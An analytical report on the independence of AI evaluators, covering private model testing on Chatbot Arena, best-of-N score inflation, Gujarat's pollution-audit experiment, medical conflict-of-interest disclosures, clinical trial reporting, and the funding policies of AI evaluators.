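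On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators, LMArena, turn millions of votes into a score for each model using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors who have not all played one another. A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of their contests, while a 10-point lead means about 51%.

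Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, a Canadian developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. The study began after they asked the organisers in November 2024 why one of Cohere's models appeared in so few contests. In those discussions, they learned that some developers were privately testing several versions of a model.

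LMArena's released data could not be used to measure how common this was, because the operators had apparently removed contests with private models. So the researchers collected their own data. Between January and March 2025, their program visited the site and recorded 5,864 contests, about 150 a day. It asked the two models in each contest "Who are you?" and recorded their code names and answers. LMArena discards votes where a model has revealed its identity, so these visits should not have affected the ranking. As a further precaution, the program asked a question with one obvious answer, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie.

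Models with code names such as "kronus", "polus" and "flywheel" answered that they were Llama, trained by Meta. The researchers counted 27 private Meta models in the run-up to Llama 4's release in April 2025. Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. A separate leaderboard for models that can read images had 16 more from Meta, bringing its total to 43. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

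The count of 27 private Meta models is an estimate. The researchers had 73 answers from "Kronus" that named its maker, but four answers or fewer for seven of the 27. Models' answers about their origins can also be wrong. Anyone can build on Llama, and two private Nvidia models gave the name "Llama Nemotron" in their answers. Several of LMArena's own experimental systems passed questions on to other companies' models, so their answers identified them as ChatGPT. The researchers had to reassign these systems by hand. No answer from another 14 private models revealed a maker, and some of those models could also have been Meta's.

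The basic finding is solid, however. In a statement published in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the operators confirmed that they had helped Meta test Llama 4 before its release and had done the same for many other developers. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* uses "one provider" in place of Meta's name in the version for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

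### Was the policy secret?

Singh and colleagues call private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It said large companies tested more because they made more models. It also pointed out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere submitted private models only to measure how much private testing helped, and had never done so before.

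Both sides are partly right. LMArena had published a rule about testing unreleased models. But in the same response it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers could test multiple variants, which suggests the existing version did not. The scale of the testing was also news to outsiders. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI models, knew that companies previewed models on the site but was still surprised by how many there were.

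LMArena has since changed its rules. Under the policy that LMArena (2025) updated in September, all developers may test several variants and get the results privately. If a company then releases one of these models, LMArena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after the release. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on the number of private variants and permanent publication of every score. The policy includes neither, and readers still have no official count of how many private variants a new, highly ranked model was chosen from.

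### How much the best of 27 gains

That number matters because every score contains some luck. If a developer tests *N* equally good variants, their scores will still differ because different visitors vote on different answers. A developer that publishes only the highest score is therefore publishing the one that benefited most from luck.

This calculation of the expected gain assumes that every variant has the same true score and gets the same number of votes, and that each measured score is the true score plus an independent random error. The errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. Each score then has a 97.4% chance of falling below 1.95σ above the true score. The chance that all 27 do is 0.974^27, or about one half. The highest of the 27 scores is therefore more than 1.95σ above the true score about half the time, and on average it is almost exactly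 2σ above.

For two evenly matched models, Singh and colleagues put σ at about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The expected gains are then:

| Variants tested (*N*) | Expected gain in units of σ | Gain after 1,000 votes each | Gain after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
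| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Going from 1 variant to 10 produces more than twice the gain of going from 10 to 50.

Both sides published estimates of how many points a developer gains by picking the highest score among 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each. LMArena's estimate is about 11 points. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 because they use the formula σ√(2 ln *N*), which is accurate only for very large *N*. For 27 variants, it gives 2.6σ when the correct value is 2.0σ. The exact answer for 50 variants is 14 points. A 13-point advantage would let a model win about 52% of its contests against an equal. Even an advantage that small can change a model's rank, because the leaderboard is crowded. When the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and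 four other models ranked between them. LMArena rightly replied that this gap was within the margin of error, but a developer that picks the higher score benefits from the same chance differences.

Singh and colleagues also simulated much larger gains, but reported them inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ in quality, which the researchers chose. This is a good objection, so the 100-point figure is not a reliable estimate of what Meta gained.

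### When the variants are not equally good

Real variants differ in quality, which is why a developer tests them to find the best one. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an illustrative value that Singh and colleagues also use, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points, and the highest of 27 variants will score about 42 points above the average.

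Most of this gain is real, although it looks far worse than 13 points. On average, the winner is 38 points better than the typical variant, and luck adds only about 4. LMArena made this argument in words, saying that large gains have to come from better models and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as bias, which overstates how inaccurate the published score is. Their case about fairness is stronger, because a rival with equally good models and only one attempt would score about 40 points lower.

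A higher Arena rank also shows only that Arena voters preferred a model. When Llama 4 came out, one of its models rose to second place, and people who tried Llama 4 couldn't see why. Willison recounts that Meta had entered a different model from the one it released. Press reports described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality".

If the other assumptions are wrong, the gain from luck could be smaller or larger than estimated. Meta may have tested some variants to answer technical questions and picked its final model for other reasons, which would make the gain smaller. A developer may also withdraw a variant after only a few votes, when luck plays a larger part.

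Votes cast after the release reduce the problem, because they come after the selection. If LMArena used only those votes, the advantage from luck would disappear. If it combines them with the old ones, the advantage shrinks more slowly. An initial advantage of 13 points from 3,000 votes falls to about 8 after 2,000 new votes and to 3 after 9,000. New votes help only if people are voting on the same model as before.

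### Who gets the data

Private testing also gives a developer data. If a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can see what visitors ask it in each contest. Singh and colleagues estimated from the number of contests that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for all 83 models with downloadable weights but restrictive licences combined.

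LMArena complained that the researchers put open models at only 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. But the two sides counted differently. Singh and colleagues put models with fully open licences in a separate group, which had 8.9% of the data. Adding that to the 29.7% gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

Some of the inequality came from how often LMArena showed each model. At the extreme, one OpenAI model appeared in 34 of the 100 contests that Singh and colleagues recorded on 28 February 2025, whereas models from the start-up Reka never appeared in more than 3.3% of a day's contests. The one-day sample is small, and LMArena says publicly that it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them. The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although LMArena's code listed only 47 as retired. LMArena promised to mark retired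 models clearly, and its 2025 policy refers to a public list of them.

To test whether the data was useful, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model with different shares of Arena data. They compared each version with one of Meta's small Llama models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, and another AI model judged the answers. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the version with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test did not improve, so the models had apparently become better at Arena questions in particular.

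LMArena objected that ArenaHard, unlike Chatbot Arena, uses fixed questions and no human votes. The experiment therefore can't show how many places a developer would gain on the real leaderboard. It does make some advantage likely, because ArenaHard rankings closely follow Chatbot Arena's and because users repeat prompts. About 7% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 were submitted again, word for word, in January.

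### How outsiders found out

Outsiders learned about FrontierMath's funding because OpenAI allowed Epoch to reveal it. The dated versions of the paper showed that Epoch had added the acknowledgement on the day of the o3 announcement, which made people suspicious. The versions did not show who owned the problems. The public learned that because a contributor complained publicly and Epoch answered within days. If OpenAI had refused permission, or Epoch had stayed silent, the public might still know only that OpenAI gave "support".

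Chatbot Arena's private models appeared under code names on a public website, so the researchers could count them without permission or a leak. A conversation with the organisers gave them a reason to look. Their count starts in January 2025, and because the released data leaves out private contests, nobody outside can go back and count the variants from 2024. An outsider who suspects something similar elsewhere should start recording before asking questions.

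Other people could check the Arena study's figure of 27 against a published list of code names and answers. The FrontierMath exchange brought out contract terms that data collection would not have revealed, but only in Epoch's own words.

### Arrangements that would leave no trace

Small changes would be enough to hide either arrangement completely. A developer could instruct its private models not to reveal who made them. One of Amazon's, "raspberry", withheld its identity in most of its answers and revealed it in only three. With slightly stricter instructions, it would have gone unidentified, like 14 other models.

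A developer can also run the tests on its own computers. OpenAI had most of the FrontierMath problems and answers, so it could have tested 27 versions of o3 and announced only the best result, without any code names appearing publicly. There is no evidence that it did. If the versions were equally good, luck would have added at most about 5 percentage points to a score of 25%, far too little to explain the jump from 2%. But when two models are only a few points apart, readers need to know how many attempts each developer made, and for tests run inside a company they must rely on what the company reports.

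Funding is easiest to hide when a confidentiality clause has no end date and few people know about the money. FrontierMath's funding was harder to hide because the project had more than 60 contributors, a public paper and a funder that eventually wanted to announce a score. Suppose instead that a developer pays three people to review its safety tests, the contract forbids them to mention the payment, and nobody publishes anything that acknowledges a sponsor. An outsider would have no document whose revisions might reveal the payment, and probably nobody to ask.

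A funder can have an innocent reason for secrecy, such as keeping rivals from knowing which abilities it is working on. That might justify delaying disclosure, but hardly past the publication of the benchmark or of a score on it. An evaluator can insist on this limit before signing, while it still has some bargaining power. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch should have made transparency with its contributors a non-negotiable part of the deal. The conditions that evaluators proposed in September 2026 require them to disclose conflicts of interest, which would rule out a clause like OpenAI's.

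One LessWrong commenter suggested a way to detect such clauses from outside. People could regularly ask an organisation whether it has any undisclosed funders, and accept "yes", "no" or "can't reply" as an answer. If an evaluator that had always said "no" switched to "can't reply", that would suggest it had taken money from a funder it could not name. This works only if organisations with nothing to hide keep answering, because otherwise a refusal to answer would not distinguish them from the rest. A contract could also forbid the answer "can't reply", which would leave the evaluator to choose between refusing the money and lying.

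## Evidence from pollution audits and payments to doctors

Nobody knows how many AI evaluators leave ties to developers out of their reports, because outsiders have no second set of records to compare with what evaluators disclose. Researchers studying pollution audits and medicine have had one. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists had engineers repeat auditors' pollution readings at factories and found that the auditors had made up many of theirs. In the United States, drug and device companies must report what they pay doctors, so anyone can compare those reports with the doctors' own disclosures. Many American clinical trials also have a legal deadline for posting results, so outsiders can count the results that are missing.

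### Factories that hired their own auditors

Gujarat's High Court introduced compulsory pollution audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each factory with high pollution potential had to hire and pay an audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent their report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

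The rules included safeguards against cheating. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factory owners all said the system produced unreliable information.

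Audit prices also looked suspiciously low. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At such low prices, some auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They left 240 factories in the usual system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one with four parts:

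1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
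4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories in the usual system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

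The problem is clearest in the results for dust from factory boilers. Auditors in the usual system reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit and that 73% emitted between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found only 41% within the limit and 19% in that range. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so one mismatch proves little, but chance can't explain why so many more of the auditors' readings than the colleges' fell just below the limit.

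In the usual system, nearly 85% of the auditors' readings across all pollutants met the limits, compared with 56% of the colleges'. The new system cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5, so false reports of compliance fell by roughly 80%. Some auditors still cheated. In the new system, 39% of the auditors' dust readings fell in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

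About 30% of factories filed no audit report in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison if the missing ones were unusually dirty. Duflo and colleagues adjusted for this by giving more weight to factories that resembled the missing ones. The adjustment reduced the estimated drop in false reports from 23 points to 19, which is still large.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at factories in the new system than at those in the usual system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (the typical spread of the readings). This estimate is much less certain than the one for false reports, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. It also depends on a few very dirty factories in the usual system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they had good reasons to think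 those readings were real.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. These factories also had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

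J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that factories cut their emissions of air and water pollutants by 28%. In the original paper, the drop in water pollution was fairly clear, but the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

Gujarat made random assignment of auditors compulsory in 2015. Software now picks each factory's auditor, and the factory pays a fixed price. J-PAL says the regulator adopted the tested reforms, but it doesn't mention repeat readings or bonuses for accuracy when describing the new rules, so the state may have adopted only part of what the researchers tested.

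### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every factory in the new system got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had only 473 factories, too few to test each part separately, and they expected some parts to be useless alone. If factories can still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when somebody repeats their readings. If auditors are paid more but nobody checks their work, they can invent the numbers and keep the extra money or hand it back to the factory. Assigning auditors at random doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

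The evidence is weaker for two of the parts, the bonuses for accuracy and the repeated readings. When the bonuses began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the usual system. The researchers didn't randomise the timing, so this is evidence for the bonuses only if nothing else changed for those auditors at the same time. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated at a factory in the usual system also became more accurate there, probably because they realised it could happen again. The researchers call that result tentative.

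The experiment rules out the possibility that the new system simply attracted more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a factory in the new system than at one in the old system. This also makes it unlikely that auditors became honest because they were richer, since extra income would have helped a firm do better work at all the factories it audited.

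That result matters for AI because people often defend an evaluator by pointing to its integrity. In Gujarat, the same firm was fairly truthful under one contract and unreliable under another. Anthropic chose Accenture as an evaluator and pays it directly, as factories did with their auditors under the old system. This doesn't show that Accenture will write a false report, but the terms on which it works are better evidence of its reliability than its reputation is.

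Gujarat's old system may have been so bad that almost any reform would have helped, and AI evaluators may have more reason to protect their reputations. They often publish under their own names, and a discredited report could end an organisation that depends on its reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can matter more in markets with few auditors, but they say that American experience, where a few large firms dominate financial auditing and credit ratings, suggests that reputation isn't enough without oversight.

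### Checking doctors against the companies that pay them

An outsider can show that a report is wrong by repeating a measurement, but needs a record from the payer to find out whether somebody hid a payment. In American medicine, a federal programme called Open Payments has collected such records since 1 August 2013. As *Industry payments to physician journal editors* explains, manufacturers of drugs and medical devices must report the payments they make to physicians and teaching hospitals or risk large fines. The government publishes the data in a searchable database.

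Medical journals also ask authors to declare their conflicts of interest. Companies separately record their payments to doctors, so researchers can check the declarations against the companies' records.

Baraldi, Picozzo and colleagues (2022), in *A cross-sectional examination of conflict-of-interest disclosures of physician-authors*, compared doctors' disclosures with the payments that companies had reported making to them from 2014 to 2016. The 118 doctors had published clinical trials in two leading journals, the New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA. Excluding research payments, 106 of the doctors had received money from companies, and 86 of those (81%) had failed to disclose at least some of it.

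The 81% includes doctors who left out a little as well as doctors who left out everything. In the interview *High Rates of Financial Conflict-of-Interest Non-Disclosure in High-Impact US Medical Journals*, the researchers said that 20 of the 106 doctors disclosed every payment, 33 disclosed none, and the rest disclosed some. Just over half of the 106 disclosed at least half of the money they received.

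Doctors also left large payments undisclosed. The 23 best-paid doctors received $6.32 million of the $7.48 million total and did not disclose $3.00 million. The researchers took no position on whether doctors meant to hide anything. According to Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, the researchers called the nondisclosure a "process problem" rather than a "people problem" because the pattern was similar in both journals and for large and small payments.

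*Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research*, a review of studies on a surgical implant, is more useful for judging how far to trust a declaration of no conflicts of interest. It compares what 247 American doctors declared in 56 studies with what Open Payments recorded for them over three years.

| What the author declared | More than $100 on record | $100 or less on record |
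|---|---|---|
| A conflict of interest | 28 | 5 |
| No conflict of interest | 101 | 81 |
| Nothing either way | 20 | 12 |

Of the 247 doctors, 149 (60%) had received more than $100. Of the 182 who explicitly declared no conflict, 101 (55%) had received that much, and a reader would have learned almost nothing from those declarations. The declarations identified 28 of the 149 paid doctors, so *d* in the earlier calculation on clean checks was only about 0.19.

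These numbers make the doctors look somewhat worse than they were. A payment of $100 over three years is small, and 54 of the paid authors who declared no conflict had received less than $1,000. Some of the money may also have been unrelated to mesh.

### How matching goes wrong

Two records can disagree even when nobody hid a payment. *Contemporary Analysis of Inconsistencies Between Physician-reported Disclosures at the AAOS Annual Meeting* (Bovonratwet, Islam and colleagues, 2022) compared disclosures by 1,380 authors at an orthopaedic surgeons' conference with Open Payments records and found inconsistencies for 482 of them (35%). The study counted an inconsistency in any category of payment, so a surgeon who declared a consulting fee as a speaking fee could be counted along with one who declared nothing.

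Matching authors to payment records is also error-prone. When Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky (2025), in *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting*, could not find an author in the database, they searched Google, LinkedIn and employers' websites for more details. A failed search can make a paid author look unpaid, and a match to someone else with the same name can make an author seem to have hidden payments they never received.

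The payer's record also has gaps. The mesh review had to exclude 52 of the 299 authors it examined because they weren't doctors or weren't American, so Open Payments would not list them. Five of the remaining authors declared a conflict although the database showed no payment to them. They may have had ties that companies didn't have to report, or a company may have made a mistake.

Confused names and wrong categories could explain the mismatch for some of the 101 mesh researchers, but probably not for most of them. It is still sensible to ask an individual author for an explanation before making an accusation.

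### Trials with a legal deadline

Clinical trials are a good test of a promise to share data, because American law sets a deadline. Under a 2007 act, the sponsor (the organisation that starts and controls the trial) of a covered trial must post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Detailed rules on which trials the law covered took effect only in 2017, and the first trials under those rules were due to report in January 2018. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, can fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day.

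DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, repeatedly downloaded the whole register and wrote software to work out which trials were due to report results. On 16 September 2019 the register listed 316,342 trials, but the law didn't cover most of them and others weren't yet due. The researchers also set aside 666 trials that had official permission to report late, which left 4,209 due to report.

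Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of these trials (40.9%) and late for another 964, so 63.8% had results. The other 1,523 had none. Compliance had stopped improving by July 2018.

After adjusting for differences between trials, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-industry sponsors. Sponsors with many trials also did much better than those with few. The American government's trials did worst, with 31.4% reported on time, even though the government had written the rule. This suggests that many results are late because nobody has the job of posting them, and that deliberate concealment is only part of the problem.

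Results can also be published without being on the register. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* looked at 1,091 trials completed from 2014 to 2017, many of which the law may not have covered. It found results on a register for 46% of them and journal articles for 69%. Missing the legal deadline therefore does not necessarily mean that the results are hidden, although doctors have to search harder to find them.

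ClinicalTrials.gov had one gap that could matter for AI. It keeps certain fields confidential for commercial reasons, including whether a trial is part of an application to approve a new drug. Where such a field decided whether the law applied, DeVito and colleagues left the trial out to avoid wrongly accusing a sponsor, but this could also protect sponsors that had broken the law. Wrong entries in the public fields were less of a problem, because the law makes sponsors responsible for keeping their records accurate.

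More recent figures look somewhat better. The FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the overdue trials that the law very probably covered. This figure counts missing results but not late ones, so the closest comparison from 2019 is the 36.2% with no results. The two analyses may have selected trials differently, so the improvement is uncertain.

### A register without fines

DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no record that it had collected any. The FDA had told them in 2018 that it wanted sponsors to comply voluntarily.

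Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, later requested the FDA's enforcement records under freedom of information law. UAEM (2024) wrote that the FDA had still never fined anyone for a missing result. The group then petitioned for penalties and more openness. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish its preliminary warnings to sponsors but declined to impose fines. In March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, again asking for voluntary compliance.

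Public pressure seems to have had a small effect. UAEM contacted sponsors with poor records and reported in *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* that compliance among 39 of them rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. Some improved noticeably after hearing from the group, while others stayed the same or got worse. The FDA also sent its reminders at the end of that period, so it is hard to say how much of the change the campaign caused.

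In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator regularly cut off factories' electricity. It was willing to act on the better information it received, and the worst polluters responded. The trial register clearly shows everyone which sponsors are late, but for years sponsors faced little penalty for being late.

### When everyone knows who pays

The Gujarat experiment also shows why disclosing a conflict of interest may not be enough. Everybody in the old system knew that factories chose and paid their auditors, because the rules required it. The regulator would have learned nothing new from a disclosure statement in each report, and the readings would have been just as false.

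A biased report may contain too little information for a reader to correct for the bias. Under the old system, auditors reported 93 of every 100 factories as meeting the dust limit, while the repeat readings suggest that only 41 did. Even if all 41 were among the 93, a factory with a favourable report had at most a 44% chance (41/93) of complying, compared with 41% for a factory picked at random. Knowing about the auditors' conflict of interest gave the regulator reason to distrust the reports, but didn't help it identify which factories exceeded the limit. In practice, the regulator barely reviewed the reports.

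Disclosure may also fail because the conflicted person doesn't notice the bias. Duflo and colleagues discuss an earlier argument by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try. An evaluator like this could disclose every payment and still interpret each doubtful result in the company's favour. The experiment suggests that the bias can be reduced, but it took a change in incentives to get the same firms to report more truthfully.

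Disclosure is meant to help other people decide which reports to check, not to correct a report by itself. Without the companies' reports to Open Payments, nobody could have found the 101 mesh researchers who declared no conflict. A journal editor who knows about a payment can also ask for a second reviewer. Some evidence suggests that publicity can prompt a regulator to act, too. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, J-PAL's researchers helped the authorities publish star ratings of factories' emissions. Pilot results suggest that publicly rated factories were more likely to receive a notice that could lead to legal action by the regulator.

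I find this reply convincing as a case for disclosure, but it depends on someone having the power and time to follow up. If an AI evaluator discloses that a developer paid for its report and nobody repeats any of the work, readers know to be cautious but still don't know whether the model is safe.

### Could AI evaluation copy Gujarat?

Random assignment worked in Gujarat with 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of similar factories. AI has a few dozen evaluators worldwide and a handful of leading developers. Evaluators also specialise, so an organiser would have to draw separately for biology, cybersecurity and so on. Otherwise a lottery could send SecureBio to test a model's hacking skills, and it would do a worse job than the evaluator the developer would have chosen. With two or three candidates in each draw, a developer would meet every evaluator again within a few releases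 and could try to please all of them.

Changing evaluators often also has a drawback, because an embedded evaluator needs weeks or months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues expected this problem in financial auditing, where an auditor must learn a client's books, and suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year. Longer assignments could also work in AI, although they give the evaluator more time to make friends at the developer and hear about jobs there.

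Central payment would be easier to copy. Developers could pay fixed fees into a pool, as Gujarat's factories now pay a fixed price, and somebody else could choose the evaluator. The pool would need an organiser that the developers don't control, and the fee would have to cover a proper test. If it covered only three days of work, it would be too low, as the 24,000-rupee fee for Gujarat's audits was.

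Repeating the measurements is much harder with AI. Gujarat's auditors and engineers used the same equipment and procedures to measure the same pollutants, but AI evaluators have no agreed way to measure whether a model is dangerous. If one team gets a model to help with a cyberattack and another doesn't, the second team may have been dishonest, less skilled or short of time. The developer may also have changed the model between the tests, or supplied a different version from the one it released, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena.

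The small number of tests makes this worse. In the old Gujarat system, the researchers had 566 pairs of readings to compare. Suppose instead that an AI auditor repeats ten evaluations, and that evaluators are as biased as Gujarat's auditors, reporting 85% of results as safe when the true figure is 56%. If the two sets of results vary independently, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.85 × 0.15/10 + 0.56 × 0.44/10) ≈ 0.19

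The expected gap of 0.29 is only about 1.5 standard errors, so even a bias this large could easily be mistaken for chance.

A second team could instead repeat smaller pieces of the work. If an evaluator saves 500 test conversations, another team can score a random 100 of them without knowing the original scores. That would give many more comparisons and would catch an evaluator who had marked harmful answers as harmless. The second team should also choose some new questions, because rescoring wouldn't reveal that the evaluator had asked only easy ones.

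Paying evaluators for accuracy might also break the conditions that evaluators proposed in September 2026, which forbid any payment that depends on what an evaluator finds. Gujarat's bonuses depended on whether the finding matched an independent reading, whether the finding was favorable or not. That is a very different incentive from paying for a particular result, but the proposed rule, read literally, might forbid both. The conflict has no practical effect yet, because nobody could calculate the bonus fairly without an agreed measurement.

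### Two records that AI could have

AI has no known equivalent of Open Payments. The closest substitutes are developers' answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, and Epoch AI's list of its funders. Somebody could compare the two by hand, but an entry missing from one might mean only that they used different reporting thresholds or covered different years.

A proper register would require each developer to list every payment to an evaluator, with the date, amount and purpose, including in-kind support such as computing credits. It should also cover payments to the evaluators' staff. Otherwise a company could pay a senior researcher privately for advice and truthfully report that it had paid her employer nothing. Open Payments has to cover doctors and teaching hospitals across the United States. AI evaluation is a smaller field, so a register could give every evaluator an identification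 number and avoid most of the confusion over names.

The other useful record would be a list of planned tests, written before anyone knows the results. DeVito and colleagues could count missing results because sponsors had registered the trials, with completion dates, on a public site. No such list exists for the tests reported in system cards. If developers and evaluators registered each planned test with the model version and a reporting date, outsiders could count the missing results without seeing dangerous details. Developers would still have to tell the truth about which tests they planned, and small experiments during training would be too numerous to include.

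The medical rules also show why definitions matter. After Congress passed its law in 2007, disagreements about which trials it covered hampered outside checks for about a decade. An AI register could face similar disagreements over what counts as an "evaluation", just as Google and its critics disagreed about whether an "experimental" model counted as released.

Neither record would show an informal job offer. Until developers also publish what they pay evaluators, outsiders have to start with what evaluators choose to declare.

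## What evaluators disclose about money, shares and job offers

The main shared rule for how AI evaluators declare their ties is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, whose first version dates from December 2025. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio among its authors. People at three well-known evaluators therefore helped write the rules that their own employers follow. In medicine, by contrast, journal editors write the disclosure rules that authors must follow.

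*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's access, resources, freedom to analyse the results, and openness about methods. The standard covers one evaluation at a time. An organisation could meet it in one evaluation and miss it in a later one, so a reader needs the checklist for the particular report.

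### What AEF-1 forbids

Three clauses deal with independence. Section 2.2, as quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), requires that the "system provider" (the developer whose model is under test) "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict of interest policy. Section 2.4 requires them to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and a checklist breaks this duty into specific questions, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.

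Of the three sections, only 2.2 prohibits a tie. Section 2.4 doesn't stop an evaluator from using someone who also works for the developer, as long as the evaluator tells readers.

| Tie | How AEF-1 treats it |
|---|---|
| The developer controls the evaluator | Forbidden (2.2) |
| A competitor of the developer owns part of the evaluator | Evaluator must disclose it (2.4) |
| A team member also works for the developer or a direct competitor | Evaluator must disclose it (2.4) |
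| A team member used to work for the developer, or is discussing a job there | No specific question, only the general duty in 2.4 |
| A team member's brother or sister owns shares in the developer | No specific question, only the general duty in 2.4 |

Someone discussing a job with the company she is evaluating has a potential conflict of interest on any ordinary reading, so the general duty to disclose conflicts should cover her. Outsiders can't easily check compliance with such a general duty, though. They can show that a "No" to the checklist's question about current employment is false if a team member appears on the company's staff page. But if the evaluator leaves out a former job, it can say it didn't consider the job relevant, and nobody can prove otherwise.

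*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes as a minimum that evaluators should "signal any potential conflicts of interest". This has the same weakness, because it covers everything in principle but gives an outsider nothing definite to check.

Section 2.3 requires evaluators to have a policy but lets them decide how strict to make it. METR and Transluce have made opposite decisions about one of the most important sources of money.

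### Where METR and Transluce get their money

METR is funded mainly by donations, including from the British government's AI Security Institute. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by their employees or at those employees' direction. This includes money that an employee gives through a fund or foundation. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems.

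METR refuses company money, yet its *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million over six months, announced in August 2026. METR names more than a dozen of its donors, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, but adds "many others" and doesn't give an amount for each.

Transluce accepts money from employees of AI developers it exists to scrutinise. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, a total of 38%. All of it was donated without conditions on its use, and none came from the companies themselves.

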